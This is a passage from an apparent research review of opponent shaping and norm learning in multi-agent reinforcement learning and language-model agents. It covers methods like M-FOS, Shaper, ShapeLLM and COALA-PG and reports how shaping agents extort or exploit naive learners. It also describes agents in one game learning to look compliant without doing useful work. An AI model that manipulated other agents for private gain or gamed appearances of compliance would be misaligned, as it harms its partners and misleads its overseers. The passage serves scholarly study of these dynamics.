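After 100 such steps, the meta-game starts again with a fresh opponent. The shaper learns to maximise its total reward over all 100 episodes, so it can accept early losses if the other agent's later behaviour makes up for them. It sees only how the other agent has changed after each episode and learns by trial and error how its own choices affect those changes, whereas LOLA calculates the other agent's update. Lu and colleagues trained the shaper with both PPO, a common policy-gradient method, and a genetic algorithm, which tries many random variations and keeps the best. They report the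 better of the two results.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 a round against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. Against LOLA, M-FOS averaged −0.73 and LOLA −2.09, which confirmed Foerster and colleagues' suspicion that LOLA could be exploited. This result depended on the search method, however. M-FOS beat LOLA when trained with a genetic algorithm but only drew when trained with PPO, at −1.03 to −1.02.

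M-FOS doesn't always outscore its opponent. In Lu and colleagues' version of Chicken, two players can swerve or drive straight on. If only one swerves, that player loses 1 point and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, both lose 100. LOLA agents tend to start driving straight after a single update. M-FOS, which had to begin each meta-game with a random policy, gave way and averaged −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When Lu and colleagues let it learn its opening policy as well, it averaged 0.5 and the LOLA agent −1.5. Much of the advantage in Chicken seems to come from being the first to commit to driving straight.

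### Below mutual defection

The naive learner's −2.14 is lower than any average that a fixed extortion strategy could force on a player that has learned its best reply. Such a player averages at least −2, because it could always defect and earn 0 or −2 in every round. M-FOS avoids this limit by changing its policy faster than the learner can follow.

Lu and colleagues found that M-FOS begins by playing tit-for-tat until the learner has become fairly cooperative, then alternates between an extortion-like policy and plain defection. A naive learner changes its policy in small steps, so it keeps cooperating for a while after M-FOS starts defecting, receiving −3 a round. M-FOS returns to the extortion-like policy, which makes cooperation worthwhile, before the learner has learned to defect consistently.

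A rough calculation shows that this is enough to explain the scores. If a cooperating learner faced the extortioner in the table 60% of the time and constant defection the other 40%, it would average −2.14 and the shaper −0.43. M-FOS scored slightly worse than −0.43, which is unsurprising because it must first spend some episodes teaching the learner to cooperate.

Lu and colleagues tested the explanation by removing the learner's delay in adapting. They showed the learner M-FOS's next policy and let it improve for 1,000 steps before each episode, so that it always played close to its best reply. M-FOS could no longer exploit the delay, and it settled on a policy close to zero-determinant extortion. It averaged −0.71, the same score that the extortioner with a factor of 3 earns against a full cooperator.

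The switching also makes it harder to interpret such sanctions as expressing a norm. An extortioner's terms are unfair but constant, so another player could at least state them as a rule. M-FOS responds to the same conduct differently at different times. A cooperating learner gets some cooperation in return during one phase and only defection in the next, although its own behaviour has not changed. The difference is in how firmly the learner has acquired the habit of cooperating, and how much the shaper can take before the habit wears off. Only the shaper's gain explains this pattern, which makes it a clear case of a self-serving sanction.

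Lu and colleagues also tried the Coin Game, in which taking coins of the partner's colour amounts to defecting. M-FOS had access only to what had happened in past episodes, not to the learner's policy. It scored 44.26 while the naive learner it played against scored −24.62. When two naive learners played each other, they scored 4.25 each. The naive learner playing against M-FOS also began picking up more coins of its own colour, as expected if the shaping had worked.

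The Coin Game result is weaker evidence than it looks. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, found that a trained shaper can score well just by being quicker. Late in its training, it has learned to move around the grid and can take every coin before a beginner arrives. The beginner then earns so little that it hardly learns. A lopsided score may therefore come as much from the shaper depriving the learner of reward as from steering what it learns.

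### What a shaper has to remember

A shaper can influence a learner without changing its own policy between episodes. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained agents to find one fixed policy that does well over the whole course of another agent's learning. In an inner loop, a new learner adapts to the fixed policy for 50 updates. An outer loop then adjusts that policy to raise the total reward the shaper earned during those updates. Balaguer and colleagues compared the trained policy with alternatives such as tit-for-tat and constant defection in 12 two-player games. It matched the best alternative in 11 of them and clearly beat it in the prisoner's dilemma.

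The direction of the steering depends on what the designers have the shaper maximise. Balaguer and colleagues also had their agent divide a common fund among four participants, who chose how much of their own money to contribute. They rewarded the agent for the participants' total welfare. Like Baumann and colleagues' planner, it had no stake of its own. It learned a way of dividing the fund that drew larger contributions and raised welfare above what equal or proportional shares achieved. The advantage persisted in tests with 236 groups of people, although the analysis excluded 39% of responses because some participants dropped out.

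In matching pennies, one player wins a point from the other if their choices match and loses a point if they differ. A shaper with a fixed policy and no memory can do no better than choose at random, because the learner can exploit any pattern in its choices. To win, the shaper has to notice which choice the learner currently favors and anticipate how that will change.

Khan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of memory that a shaper can use for this. History covers the current episode, and a shaper needs it to respond to the other agent's last moves, as tit-for-tat does. Context covers earlier episodes and shows how the other agent has been changing. M-FOS handles the two with separate networks. Khan and colleagues' method, called Shaper, uses a single recurrent network, a kind of neural network that keeps a running summary of its past inputs. Shaper carries this summary from one episode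 to the next and clears it only when a new opponent arrives.

They compared the three methods against naive learners in games of finite length, with these average payoffs per round (the shaping agent's first):

| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper | −0.1, −2.8 | 0.9, −0.9 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 0.8, −0.8 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Two naive learners | −2.0, −2.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |

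The learner facing Shaper ended up close to the worst possible outcome, cooperating almost every round with an agent that almost always defected. The learner facing the fixed Good Shepherd policy did much better, scoring more than it would have under mutual defection. So memory made the shaping agents stronger and left their partners worse off.

In another test, Khan and colleagues froze the learner's policy after two episodes. Shaper then stopped teaching and played whatever worked best against the frozen policy, averaging −0.8 a round. A version with no memory between episodes averaged −1.25. An agent enforcing a standard would have less reason to change its conduct if it discovered that an offender could no longer learn, because everyone else could still learn the standard from the sanction.

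In a richer version of the prisoner's dilemma, shaping benefited both agents. Two agents move around a grid collecting "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and when they meet, the mix of coins each has collected determines how it plays. Pairs of naive learners earned 5.56 each per episode, while Shaper earned 22.44 and its partner 21.49. With M-FOS as the shaping agent, the partner earned more (23.88) than the shaper did (15.49). Early on, Shaper collected nearly all the coins, especially the defect coins. This left its partner with mostly cooperate coins, which seems to have let the partner learn that cooperating brought rewards.

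It is hard to predict from these results how shaping would turn out in still more complex settings. The shaping agent pursued its private interest in both versions of the game, but this left its partner much worse off in the simple version and better off in the grid version. One plausible reason is that the grid gives a shaper fewer chances to exploit an obedient partner precisely, since the two must find each other and collect coins before either can profit.

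Newer methods need less access to the other agent. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to decide how an agent should change its policy after each match. During training, they chose the agent's opponents and scored the network on the agent's return over a lifetime of 100 matches. After training, the network uses only the agent's own payoffs and the moves the agent has seen. The resulting agent had the best average score in tournaments against established shaping methods, including some that could observe their opponents' policies. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) proposes steering other agents' beliefs instead of their policy parameters. This method improved behaviour in controlled games but was sensitive to technical settings in richer games with hidden roles.

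### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, ICLR 2026) uses a method called ShapeLLM, which replaces the recurrent network's running summary with text. Before each move, the shaper's prompt gives the rules of the game, both players' last moves, and a count of how often each outcome has occurred. The naive learner's prompt contains only the rules and the last moves.

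Both agents were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and each chose its move by outputting a single token. Each training trial had five episodes of 20 rounds, with five games running in parallel. The learner updated its parameters after every episode. The shaper updated only at the end of a trial, so each of its updates reflected the effects of several learner updates. The researchers repeated the main experiments with five random seeds and had each trained pair play 100 more games.

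| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In the prisoner's dilemma used in these experiments, each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 4 and its victim gets 0. A fixed extortion strategy could score at most about 3.67. The shaper scored more than that, while its partner scored far below the 1 point it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. The result held whether the learner started out more or less inclined to cooperate, and the shaper averaged 3.97 across three starting conditions.

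The shaper reached this position in stages. It began by cooperating often, cut back sharply, and then held its cooperation steady, which kept its partner cooperating. It then slowly withdrew the rest, taking longer with partners that had initially tended to defect. By the end, the partner probably defected so rarely that it had little chance to learn that defecting would bring higher rewards, much like the lever-puller in Yang and colleagues' unequal Escape Room. It is unclear whether the partner would have kept cooperating with much longer training, because the final 100 games tested policies that were no longer changing.

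The shaper also had more information than its partner, which might have explained its success. To check this, the researchers gave one of two naive learners a running count of outcomes within each episode. Both still ended at 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma, and neither gained an advantage in matching pennies. In Chicken, the better-informed learner won 2.60 to 1.38, but it lost 1.00 to 3.00 when the researchers changed the words for its opponent's moves, which changed the opponent's initial tendencies. Those tendencies decided the result in Chicken, and extra information alone did not produce shaping. Wording affected the shaper too. When the prompt laid out the payoffs as a table, its score in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 3.50 and its partner's rose to 0.53.

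The same method produced cooperation when the shaper benefited from it. In a Stag Hunt, two naive learners settled on the safe but poor outcome in nine runs out of ten, and the average payoff was 1.30. With a shaper present, both agents averaged 3.96, close to the maximum of 4. The researchers then changed the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation gave the shaper 6 points, and left the other payoffs unchanged. The shaper led its partner to cooperate steadily and averaged 5.88, while the partner averaged 2.86. Two naive learners in this altered game still defected and got 1 each.

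The researchers considered a more obvious way to make the shaper account for both players, which was to reward it with the sum of their payoffs. This would have worked less well, because the stable outcome then has the shaper cooperating while its partner defects. The shaper gains from cooperating even with a defector, since their payoffs of 0 and 4 add up to more than the 1 and 1 they get if both defect. It therefore has little incentive to retaliate, even though retaliation would teach its partner to cooperate.

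These experiments show that language models can shape and be shaped, but the conditions were very restricted. Garcia Segura and colleagues used one small model, and they do not know whether larger models would be better at shaping others or harder to shape. Their agents had only two moves and could not talk. Agents that can negotiate might make threats or promises, and a target might ask why its partner had defected. Cooperation is also easy to identify in a game with two moves and fixed payoffs. It would be harder to identify in most dealings between deployed agents, where a shaper would first have to work out which of its partner's many possible actions were worth encouraging.

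## Sanctions as evidence of what a group disapproves of

LIO agents and shapers use sanctions to change what another agent does, and their methods work the same way whether or not anyone else approves. But an agent can also learn from sanctions that it neither gives nor receives. If the members of a group broadly agree on which behaviour is acceptable, each punishment is evidence of what they disapprove of, and an agent that sees enough punishments can predict what the group will punish.

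### Norms as a shared classification

This idea draws on *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014), which defines social norms as "community-based evaluations of behavior" that mark some behaviour as good and some as bad. An evaluation is social in this sense if people expect any representative member of the community to share it. Hadfield and Weingast compare the source of these labels to a classifier in machine learning, a function that sorts data into fixed categories, as a spam filter sorts email.

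Their model explains why people may need a shared classification before they can punish anyone effectively. Two buyers deal repeatedly with one seller, who can profit from acts that a buyer might consider a breach of contract. Each buyer has their own standard for what counts as a breach, which neither the seller nor the other buyer can observe. A buyer can punish the seller only by refusing to trade for one period. One refusal costs the seller too little to prevent a breach, but two at once are enough. The buyers cannot communicate, however, and a buyer who feels cheated has no reason to assume the other sees a breach too.

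A public source of classifications solves this problem if everyone knows that both buyers consult it. In medieval Iceland, an official called the Law Speaker declared which acts were unlawful, and ordinary citizens enforced the law. The classifications also have to be clear. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2010) found that law can coordinate enforcement only as far as it classifies behaviour unambiguously.

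A buyer who joins a boycott gives up a period of trade, even when the other buyer was the victim, so each buyer will take part only if the public classification matches its own standard often enough to justify the lost trade. The result is usually a compromise that matches neither private standard exactly. This is a strong reason to read sanctions as a group's judgement, because punishment that works only if many independent agents join in cannot serve just one of them. Hadfield and Weingast add that the need for participation protects only the agents whose help is required for enforcement.

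### How an agent learns the classification

Each agent that Vinitsky and colleagues built has to infer the group's classification from the record of who punished whom, because it has no Law Speaker to consult. Their design, the Classifier Norm Model (CNM), gives an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent a norm classifier, which predicts what the group would punish, and a motive to punish in line with those predictions.

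The record consists of sanctioning opportunities, which arise whenever an agent can fire its beam and has another agent in range. For each opportunity, the game records what the first agent saw just before it acted and whether it fired. Every agent receives the full record, including encounters it did not see, while rewards and policies stay private. Companies might be willing to share such a log even if they would never share how their systems work.

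Counting restraint as approval makes the record much larger than a list of zaps, but an agent may refrain from zapping for other reasons. It cannot zap and move in the same step, so it may not zap simply because it is moving toward food.

The classifier is a neural network, Ψ. It takes in the image c that the potential punisher saw and outputs the probability Ψ(c) of a zap. If z is 1 when a zap followed and 0 when it did not, the loss for that record is

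loss = −z · log Ψ(c) − (1 − z) · log(1 − Ψ(c))

This is the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how badly a predicted probability fits what happened. If the network assigns a zap a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11 when the zap follows and about 2.3 when it doesn't. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss. The network can predict from a single image because an agent's colour shows what it last planted.

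Because zaps are much rarer than restraint, Vinitsky and colleagues train on batches of 32 zaps and 1,024 cases of restraint, and average the loss over each set separately so that both carry equal weight. A prediction above 0.5 therefore means that zaps are more common in that situation than they are on average, not that most agents would zap there. Each zap also counts equally regardless of which agent fired it, so a few agents that zap often can supply much of the evidence.

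The second addition is an internal reward for punishing. An agent gets a bonus, α, if it zaps when its classifier's prediction is at least 0.5, and a penalty, β, if it zaps when the prediction is lower. It gets neither if it doesn't zap. In the berry game, Allelopathic Harvest, α is 0.2 and β is 0.4, while a berry is worth 1 or 2 points. The agent's policy receives the classifier's yes-or-no output as an input, so the agent can learn to zap only when it will earn the bonus.

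An agent gets no direct reward for complying, but it learns to comply because the others zap it when it does not. Vinitsky and colleagues assume that people are motivated to punish on the group's behalf, and they build that motive into their agents, so their results do not show that purely self-interested agents would develop it.

Finally, the classifier stops learning after a fixed number of steps, because successful enforcement removes the evidence it depends on. Once agents stop planting green, there are no new examples of agents zapping a green planter, and a network that keeps training can lose what it learned. In the second game, the classifier stopped learning after 50 million steps. For Allelopathic Harvest, the figure is 50 million in the main text but 100 million in the appendix. Agents can still change how they behave after that point, but not how they classify behaviour.

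### What groups of norm learners did

Sixteen agents share 384 berry sites in Allelopathic Harvest. Each site's growth rate is proportional to its colour's share of the field, so a field of one colour produces three times as many berries as an even mix of three. Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating, so each agent has an incentive to leave the planting to others. An agent may turn grey when it eats, which makes agents that eat without planting easier to spot.

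Vinitsky and colleagues ran the game 20 times. On average, groups of CNM agents spread one colour to more than half of the field and earned more in total than agents trained without the classifier and its bonus. These totals account for points lost through punishment but exclude the internal bonus.

In the second game, Clean Up with a start-up problem, a river has two kinds of pollution. Apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on removing one kind, and cleaning both equally does no more good than cleaning neither. In ten runs, the CNM groups were better at concentrating on one kind and had a higher total return.

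The agents achieved this by changing whom they zapped, not by zapping less. The number of zaps was about the same with and without CNM in the berry game, and it rose with CNM in Clean Up. In the berry game, agents that were grey or planted the second most common colour were more likely to be zapped than agents that planted the dominant colour, and CNM widened these gaps. An ordinary learner learns which colour to plant from these differences in risk.

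That shift in targets is the best evidence that the agents had come to zap by a shared standard, but the standard may have grown out of selfish zaps fired to compete for food. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may first have learned a simple pattern, such as zapping anyone who might reach a visible berry first or zapping agents of a particular colour. If so, the earliest examples came from private competition, and the bonus then gave every agent a reason to extend them.

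Agents could also learn to look compliant without doing anything useful. In an early version of the berry game, an agent that ate in a field of nearly uniform colour could turn grey, which made it look like a free-rider, and find little left to plant. Agents learned to avoid this by recolouring berries rapidly. The designers then made agents less likely to turn grey as one colour took over.

### Why some groups settle on blue

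The growth rule helps explain why some groups ended up with mostly blue berries, although no agent prefers blue. The table below shows what each agent would receive if the group ate every berry and shared each colour equally. One unit is the reward an agent would get from its share of an evenly mixed field if every berry were worth 1 point.

| Field | Agents that prefer red | Agents that prefer green |
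|---|---|---|
| Even mix of three colours | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| All blue | 3 | 3 |
| All red | 6 | 3 |
| All green | 3 | 6 |

Everyone gets more than twice as much from an all-blue field as from an even mix. A change from blue to red would double the reward of the half of the agents that like red, but the other half would gain nothing. An agent that tries to start the change alone risks getting zapped, and its few red berries hardly grow.

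Agents settle on blue because of chance events early in training, when they act almost at random. Suppose they happen to plant more blue and also zap agents that are not planting. The record then shows blue planters mostly being left alone, so the classifiers learn to approve of blue. The bonus leads agents to punish those the classifiers disapprove of, and planting blue becomes the safest choice. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect, and it explains why results varied so much from run to run.

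The blue outcome helps show whose interest a sanction serves. No agent in this game likes blue best, so a preference for the colour cannot explain why agents defend it.

### Which parts of the design matter

Vinitsky and colleagues tested changes to the design in Clean Up, with ten runs for each. When the classifier kept learning throughout, the group's return rose sharply and then fell. They suggest that the classifier may forget how to treat conduct that has disappeared, which lets the conduct come back. Or the agents may switch to cleaning so quickly that stray zaps from earlier habits hit agents that are now cooperating, and the classifier learns that cooperating deserves punishment. They could not establish which explanation was right. Either way, the stability of these norms depends partly on the designers stopping the classifier's learning at a suitable time.

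When each agent learned only from sanctions it had seen itself, the group did better than agents without CNM but worse than with the public record. Each classifier had far fewer examples, and different agents saw different ones.

The third change set both the bonus and the penalty to 0.9, instead of the usual 1 and 2. The return fell slightly but stayed above that of agents without CNM. An apple is worth 1 point, so under the lower penalty an agent could profit from zapping a well-behaved rival if this won it an extra apple. The group's classification therefore seems to hold even when agents have some incentive to punish for private gain. The test changed both the size of the two rewards and their ratio, so it does not show which mattered more.

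### Rules that protect nobody

CNM agents have to learn both what the rules are and how to enforce them. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) fixes the rules in advance to study separately how agents learn to enforce them. The paper is a fuller study of the taboos on a poisonous and a harmless berry.

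Eight agents at a time, from a population of 12, gather berries worth 4 points each. One kind is poisonous, but the poison takes effect only after 100 steps, when it cuts the value of every later berry to 1 point. By then an agent has eaten many other berries, so it is hard to learn which kind caused the loss. Under a taboo, eating the forbidden berry immediately marks the agent in a colour that only the others can see. Any agent that is zapped loses 35 points. The agent that zaps it gains 15 points if the target is marked and loses 20 if it is not.

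Köster and colleagues trained five populations with no taboos, 15 with a taboo on a poisonous berry, and 15 with both that taboo and one on a harmless berry. Agents in the populations without taboos never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, while those with either set of taboos did and earned higher total returns, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment.

Populations with the extra, pointless taboo did even better for part of training. In the fourth, fifth and sixth tenths of training, their total return was significantly higher than that of populations with one taboo. The differences in the fourth and fifth tenths remained significant after correcting for ten comparisons. Late in training, they also ate fewer forbidden berries in total, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden.

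The order in which agents learned these skills suggests why. They first stopped zapping unmarked agents, then got better at catching marked ones, and then began to avoid the forbidden berries. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, so a second taboo gives agents more practice. Better enforcement then makes the penalty for eating poison quicker and more certain, which makes it easier to learn from.

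Köster and colleagues tested agents at different stages of training by putting each one alone in a room with a single object. Agents trained under both taboos were quicker to punish a marked agent and more reluctant to approach the poisonous berry. Among populations with only the poison taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training tended to spend less time poisoned in the next fifth (a correlation of −0.79). Under both taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and could have arisen by chance.

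Every punisher in this experiment acts to earn 15 points, but the pattern of punishment still follows the rule because agents gain only by zapping marked agents. The designers chose both the rule and the reward, and Köster and colleagues say they have not shown that such punishment would evolve.

Agents can also use pointless rules to tell whether enforcement is still working. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule "silly" if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. In their example, men of the Awá people of Brazil use dark feathers on their arrows, and the community mocks and avoids the one man who uses bright feathers. Without that reaction, an observer might think the dark feathers were just a habit. His arrows harm nobody, so the reaction is good evidence of a rule, and it is hard to see what any individual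 gains by enforcing it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 agents, some of whom punish violations as bystanders. When an important rule applies, the potential victim gains 1 point if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not, so staying in the group is worthwhile only if more than half of its members are punishers. Agents do not know what share are punishers, but they see in every interaction whether the bystander is one. Under a silly rule the victim has nothing at stake, so the agent learns this while losing at most the small amount that punishers give up to signal their willingness to punish.

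In one test, 60% of the agents were punishers, but each agent was only as confident in that figure as if it had seen two others before. Meeting a single non-punisher cuts such an agent's estimate from 60% to 40%. An agent with the equivalent of 50 past observations would have to meet 11 non-punishers in a row before its estimate fell below half. Silly rules let uncertain agents collect more observations between the interactions that matter. When nine in ten interactions involved a silly rule and signalling reduced payoffs only slightly, about 75% of the groups survived for 250 rounds, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before stabilising.

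When the true share of punishers fell to 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up faster, which benefited their members because they were losing by staying. This advantage disappeared when agents were already confident about enforcement, because the signals then lowered their payoffs without giving them new information. In that case, the groups with the most silly rules were the most likely to collapse.

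### Language models as norm learners

CNM agents take tens of millions of steps to learn a norm because they learn by adjusting network parameters. Language-model agents could learn one much faster by reading about a few sanctions in their prompt. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* defines a sanction in a way that suits such agents, as information from other people that reverses which of two actions the target is more likely to take. A sanction in this sense need not reduce the target's reward.

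Agents can also infer rules without seeing any sanctions. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes agents that infer explicit rules from how experienced members of a group behave. The agents learned norms quickly, passed them on as the population changed, and converged on shared norms even when there were none at the start. This weakens the claim that sanctions are necessary for learning what a norm requires. But these agents comply because they are designed with a reason to, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan leave open what would motivate agents without one. An agent that sees only behaviour may also mistake a common habit for a rule.

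A group may also follow only one of several authorities that announce rules. *Normative Modules* (2024) tests language-model agents in an orchard where institutions approve or disapprove of ways of harvesting. Agents with a component for reasoning about norms were better than those without it at noticing when the rest of the group ignored an institution, and they then ignored it too. This fits Hadfield and Weingast's account, in which an announced rule has force only if people expect each other to act on it.

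*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct test so far of learning from sanctions. In this benchmark, a language-model agent enters a simulated place such as a café or a shop, with six to ten agents in all, and has 200 steps to work out a hidden rule. The 50 possible rules are arbitrary, such as queueing in a zigzag or leaving by a particular door. A red cross appears on any agent that breaks the rule, and at least one of the other agents breaks it during the learning period. The newcomer then has to complete new tasks without breaking the rule, using only the description of it that it wrote while learning.

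Li and colleagues tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best completed the task without a violation in 55.3% of test episodes. Models sometimes corrected themselves after receiving a red cross, but they learned little from the crosses that others received. This is a serious weakness in an agent meant to learn what a group disapproves of, because it has to break each rule to discover it. Training models to predict which actions the group permits, both for themselves and for others, is close to what CNM's classifier does. This training helped somewhat, but it barely improved their ability to learn from other agents' behaviour. The benchmark also removes the hardest part of the problem, because crosses appear for every violation and nothing else, and no agent punishes for private gain.

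In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) made the evidence less clear. A newcomer, run by a small language model, joins two others that discuss exam questions and refuse to share their reasoning with anyone who breaks a hidden style rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". They do not explain what was wrong. A newcomer that only remembered past discussions mostly failed to learn the rules, even when a much stronger model handled the memory. Adding a component designed to infer norms helped considerably, though more for some kinds of rule than others.

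Wynn and colleagues then gave the established members personal quirks that nobody enforced, such as writing entirely in lower case. The newcomers copied the quirks along with the rule, and those that followed the rule best also tended to copy the most. Components that compared accepted messages with rejected ones, or that tracked the others' expectations, reduced the copying but did not stop it. The copying continued even when a quirk used up much of the available length, such as opening with a sonnet under a limit of 200 words. With the strongest model supplying the component, both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half. Young children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside. The models could not pick out, from the behaviour they observed, the part that the group's sanctions upheld.

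Sanctions may also fail to make language-model agents more cooperative. In experiments where people can pay to punish those who contribute little to a common fund, punishment usually raises contributions. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that punishment lowered contributions in four of the nine models for which the comparison was possible. A norm learner that joined such a group could correctly identify what its members punish and still be wrong about the effect of the punishment.

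### Accurate readings of bad norms

An agent that treats the public record of sanctions as evidence of what its group disapproves of can predict what those around it will punish. When many agents do this, they can agree on one way of cooperating instead of each favouring its own. This does not show that what they agree on is good. Vinitsky and colleagues say that there may be games in which their agents would settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms. They count this as an advantage for modelling human societies, where norms can entrench inefficient economies or discriminate against whole classes of people. They also warn that the benefits of a norm may not outweigh the effort of upholding it.

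The classifier also cannot tell an unfair norm from a fair one, because its data contain only what each potential punisher saw and whether it fired. If most agents in a group zapped a minority for its colour, a newcomer would learn to do the same and earn the bonus for it. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, the seller is punished only if both buyers support the rule, so each buyer can veto rules that ignore its interests. A minority in the berry game has no such veto, because a single attacker can remove an agent by hitting it twice.

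## The case that mutual steering ends in cooperation

The shapers described so far mostly faced partners that could not shape them back. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a shaper loses its advantage when its partner can also shape, because two agents that try to extort each other end up teaching each other to cooperate. If they are right, self-interested steering may not need to be prevented, as long as every agent is capable of it.

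### From extortion to cooperation

The argument has three steps:

1. An agent that takes its partner's learning into account does best against a naive learner by extorting it.
2. When two such agents meet, each one's extortion gives the other a reason to cooperate more.
3. Agents learn extortion from meeting naive learners and give it up from meeting each other, so a mixed population supplies both pressures.

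Press and Dyson's algebra shows how mutual extortion can, surprisingly, begin to lead to cooperation. Suppose agent 2 enforces an extortion factor of 3 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agent 1 then receives a quarter of the pair's joint gain over mutual defection, whatever it does, and cannot increase that share by bargaining harder. Each cooperative move adds a net 1 point to the joint gain, so agent 1 earns most when both players cooperate as often as possible.

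If agent 1 is an extortioner too, agent 2 is in the same position. If their strategies were fixed, each would get −2, because each can gain three times as much as the other only if both gain nothing. If they are still learning, each can do better by cooperating more. But the algebra applies only at the start of learning, since a strategy stops enforcing the exact ratio once it changes.

Meulemans and colleagues tested each step using exact gradients and agents that remember one round. A shaper learned to extort naive learners even when it started by always defecting. When two shapers trained this way then trained against each other, they moved from extortion to cooperation. Cooperation also emerged in groups that mixed shapers with naive learners, but groups of shapers alone stayed in mutual defection. In such a group, no agent sees another learn, so none has evidence that retaliation could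 change a partner's behaviour. This route to cooperation therefore depends on having agents that others can exploit.

Lu and colleagues had already used a similar sequence to train M-FOS against itself. They started with only naive learners as partners, then gradually raised the chance that a partner was another M-FOS agent until all of them were. Pairs trained on this schedule averaged −1.01 each a round, almost exactly the payoff for mutual cooperation, and mostly played tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game they scored 20.56 each, far more than two naive learners did. Lu and colleagues introduced the schedule because agents that train only against each other are unstable and depend heavily on their starting policies. According to the three-step argument, the schedule works because the agents learn to extort before they meet partners that extort them.

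The argument also helps explain why two LOLA agents cooperate in this game, averaging −1.09 each in Lu and colleagues' tests, although each assumes that the other is naive. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner's next updates, starting from its real partner's current policy. After a few simulated updates, the learner still plays much like the real partner, which is itself a shaper, so both pressures are present. When Meulemans and colleagues increased the number of simulated updates, the resemblance faded and cooperation broke down. A new naive learner trained against one of the resulting policies ended up cooperating on unfair terms, so the two LOLA agents had been trying to extort each other rather than simply learning to defect.

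### Giving an action credit for what it teaches

Exact gradients are available only in very small games. For larger ones, Meulemans and colleagues derived COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), which learns from sampled play. It addresses a difficulty caused by batching. A naive learner usually plays many games, say B, in parallel and makes one update from all of them. The shaper's actions in one game change that update only slightly, but the updated learner then plays in all B games.

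COALA-PG therefore credits each of the shaper's actions with

(1/B) · (reward in the rest of this episode, in this game) + (1/B) · (reward in all later episodes, added up over all B games)

and makes actions with more credit more probable. An ordinary policy gradient would count later rewards only in the game where the action took place. It would miss most of the benefit of teaching the partner, and the immediate gain from defecting would dominate. COALA-PG needs neither the partner's parameters nor its learning rule.

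In the prisoner's dilemma, the shapers were recurrent networks with access to every earlier episode against the current partner, while naive learners had access only to the current episode. Nobody told the shapers which kind of partner they had. When trained in a group containing both kinds of learner, the shapers cooperated with each other and extorted the naive learners. The same networks defected when the researchers trained them with M-FOS's update rule, which gives too much weight to the current episode. COALA-PG agents also did not cooperate when the group contained no naive learners.

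The researchers then used a two-player version of Cleanup in which either agent can zap the other. COALA-PG agents got naive learners to do more of the cleaning and less of the zapping. The naive learners still earned more than they did with partners trained by other methods, because the river was cleaner and more apples grew. Two COALA-PG agents divided the cleaning more fairly than agents trained by other methods and zapped each other less than in the games with naive learners.

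### Learners that adapt within a game

The designers of these experiments still have to supply the naive learners and make them update often while the shapers update rarely. Weis and colleagues, including Meulemans, removed this division between naive learners and shapers. In their version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays half its 100-round games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. It doesn't know which kind of opponent it faces, so it has to infer the opponent's strategy from its moves and adjust during the game. This makes it a kind of naive learner within a single game, while slower updates to its parameters teach it to exploit opponents that adapt.

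The experiments used two training methods, A2C and Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). A2C is a standard policy-gradient method. PPI trains a network to predict moves and rewards, uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and shifts the agent towards moves with higher simulated returns. Across ten runs, both methods led to cooperation between the learning agents.

Cooperation collapsed when the researchers removed the fixed strategies. It also collapsed when they kept those strategies but told each agent at the start of a game what it was facing, by giving it either a fixed strategy's exact probabilities or a signal that its partner was another learner. An agent with this information doesn't need to work out its partner during the game, so a learning partner has little chance to influence it. Cooperation that depends on agents not knowing what kind of partner they face is awkward for deployed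 agents, because reputations and most systems of enforcement require agents to be identifiable.

Weis and colleagues also built the mechanism in stages. They first trained an agent only against fixed strategies and found that it worked out the best reply to each one within a game. They then froze its parameters, so that it could adapt during games but not between them, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it. In this report's payoffs, the extortioner averaged about −1.1 a round with PPI and −0.75 with A2C. Finally, they trained two such extortioners against each other. Each drew the other towards cooperation during games, and the parameter updates then reinforced the change.

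The results of the last stage were less stable with A2C. Over five runs, the pairs initially moved towards cooperation, but some could later fall back into mutual defection, which the researchers attributed to unstable training. These pairs no longer met any fixed strategies, so they may also have stopped adapting in the way that made them open to influence.

### Reciprocity in the learning rule

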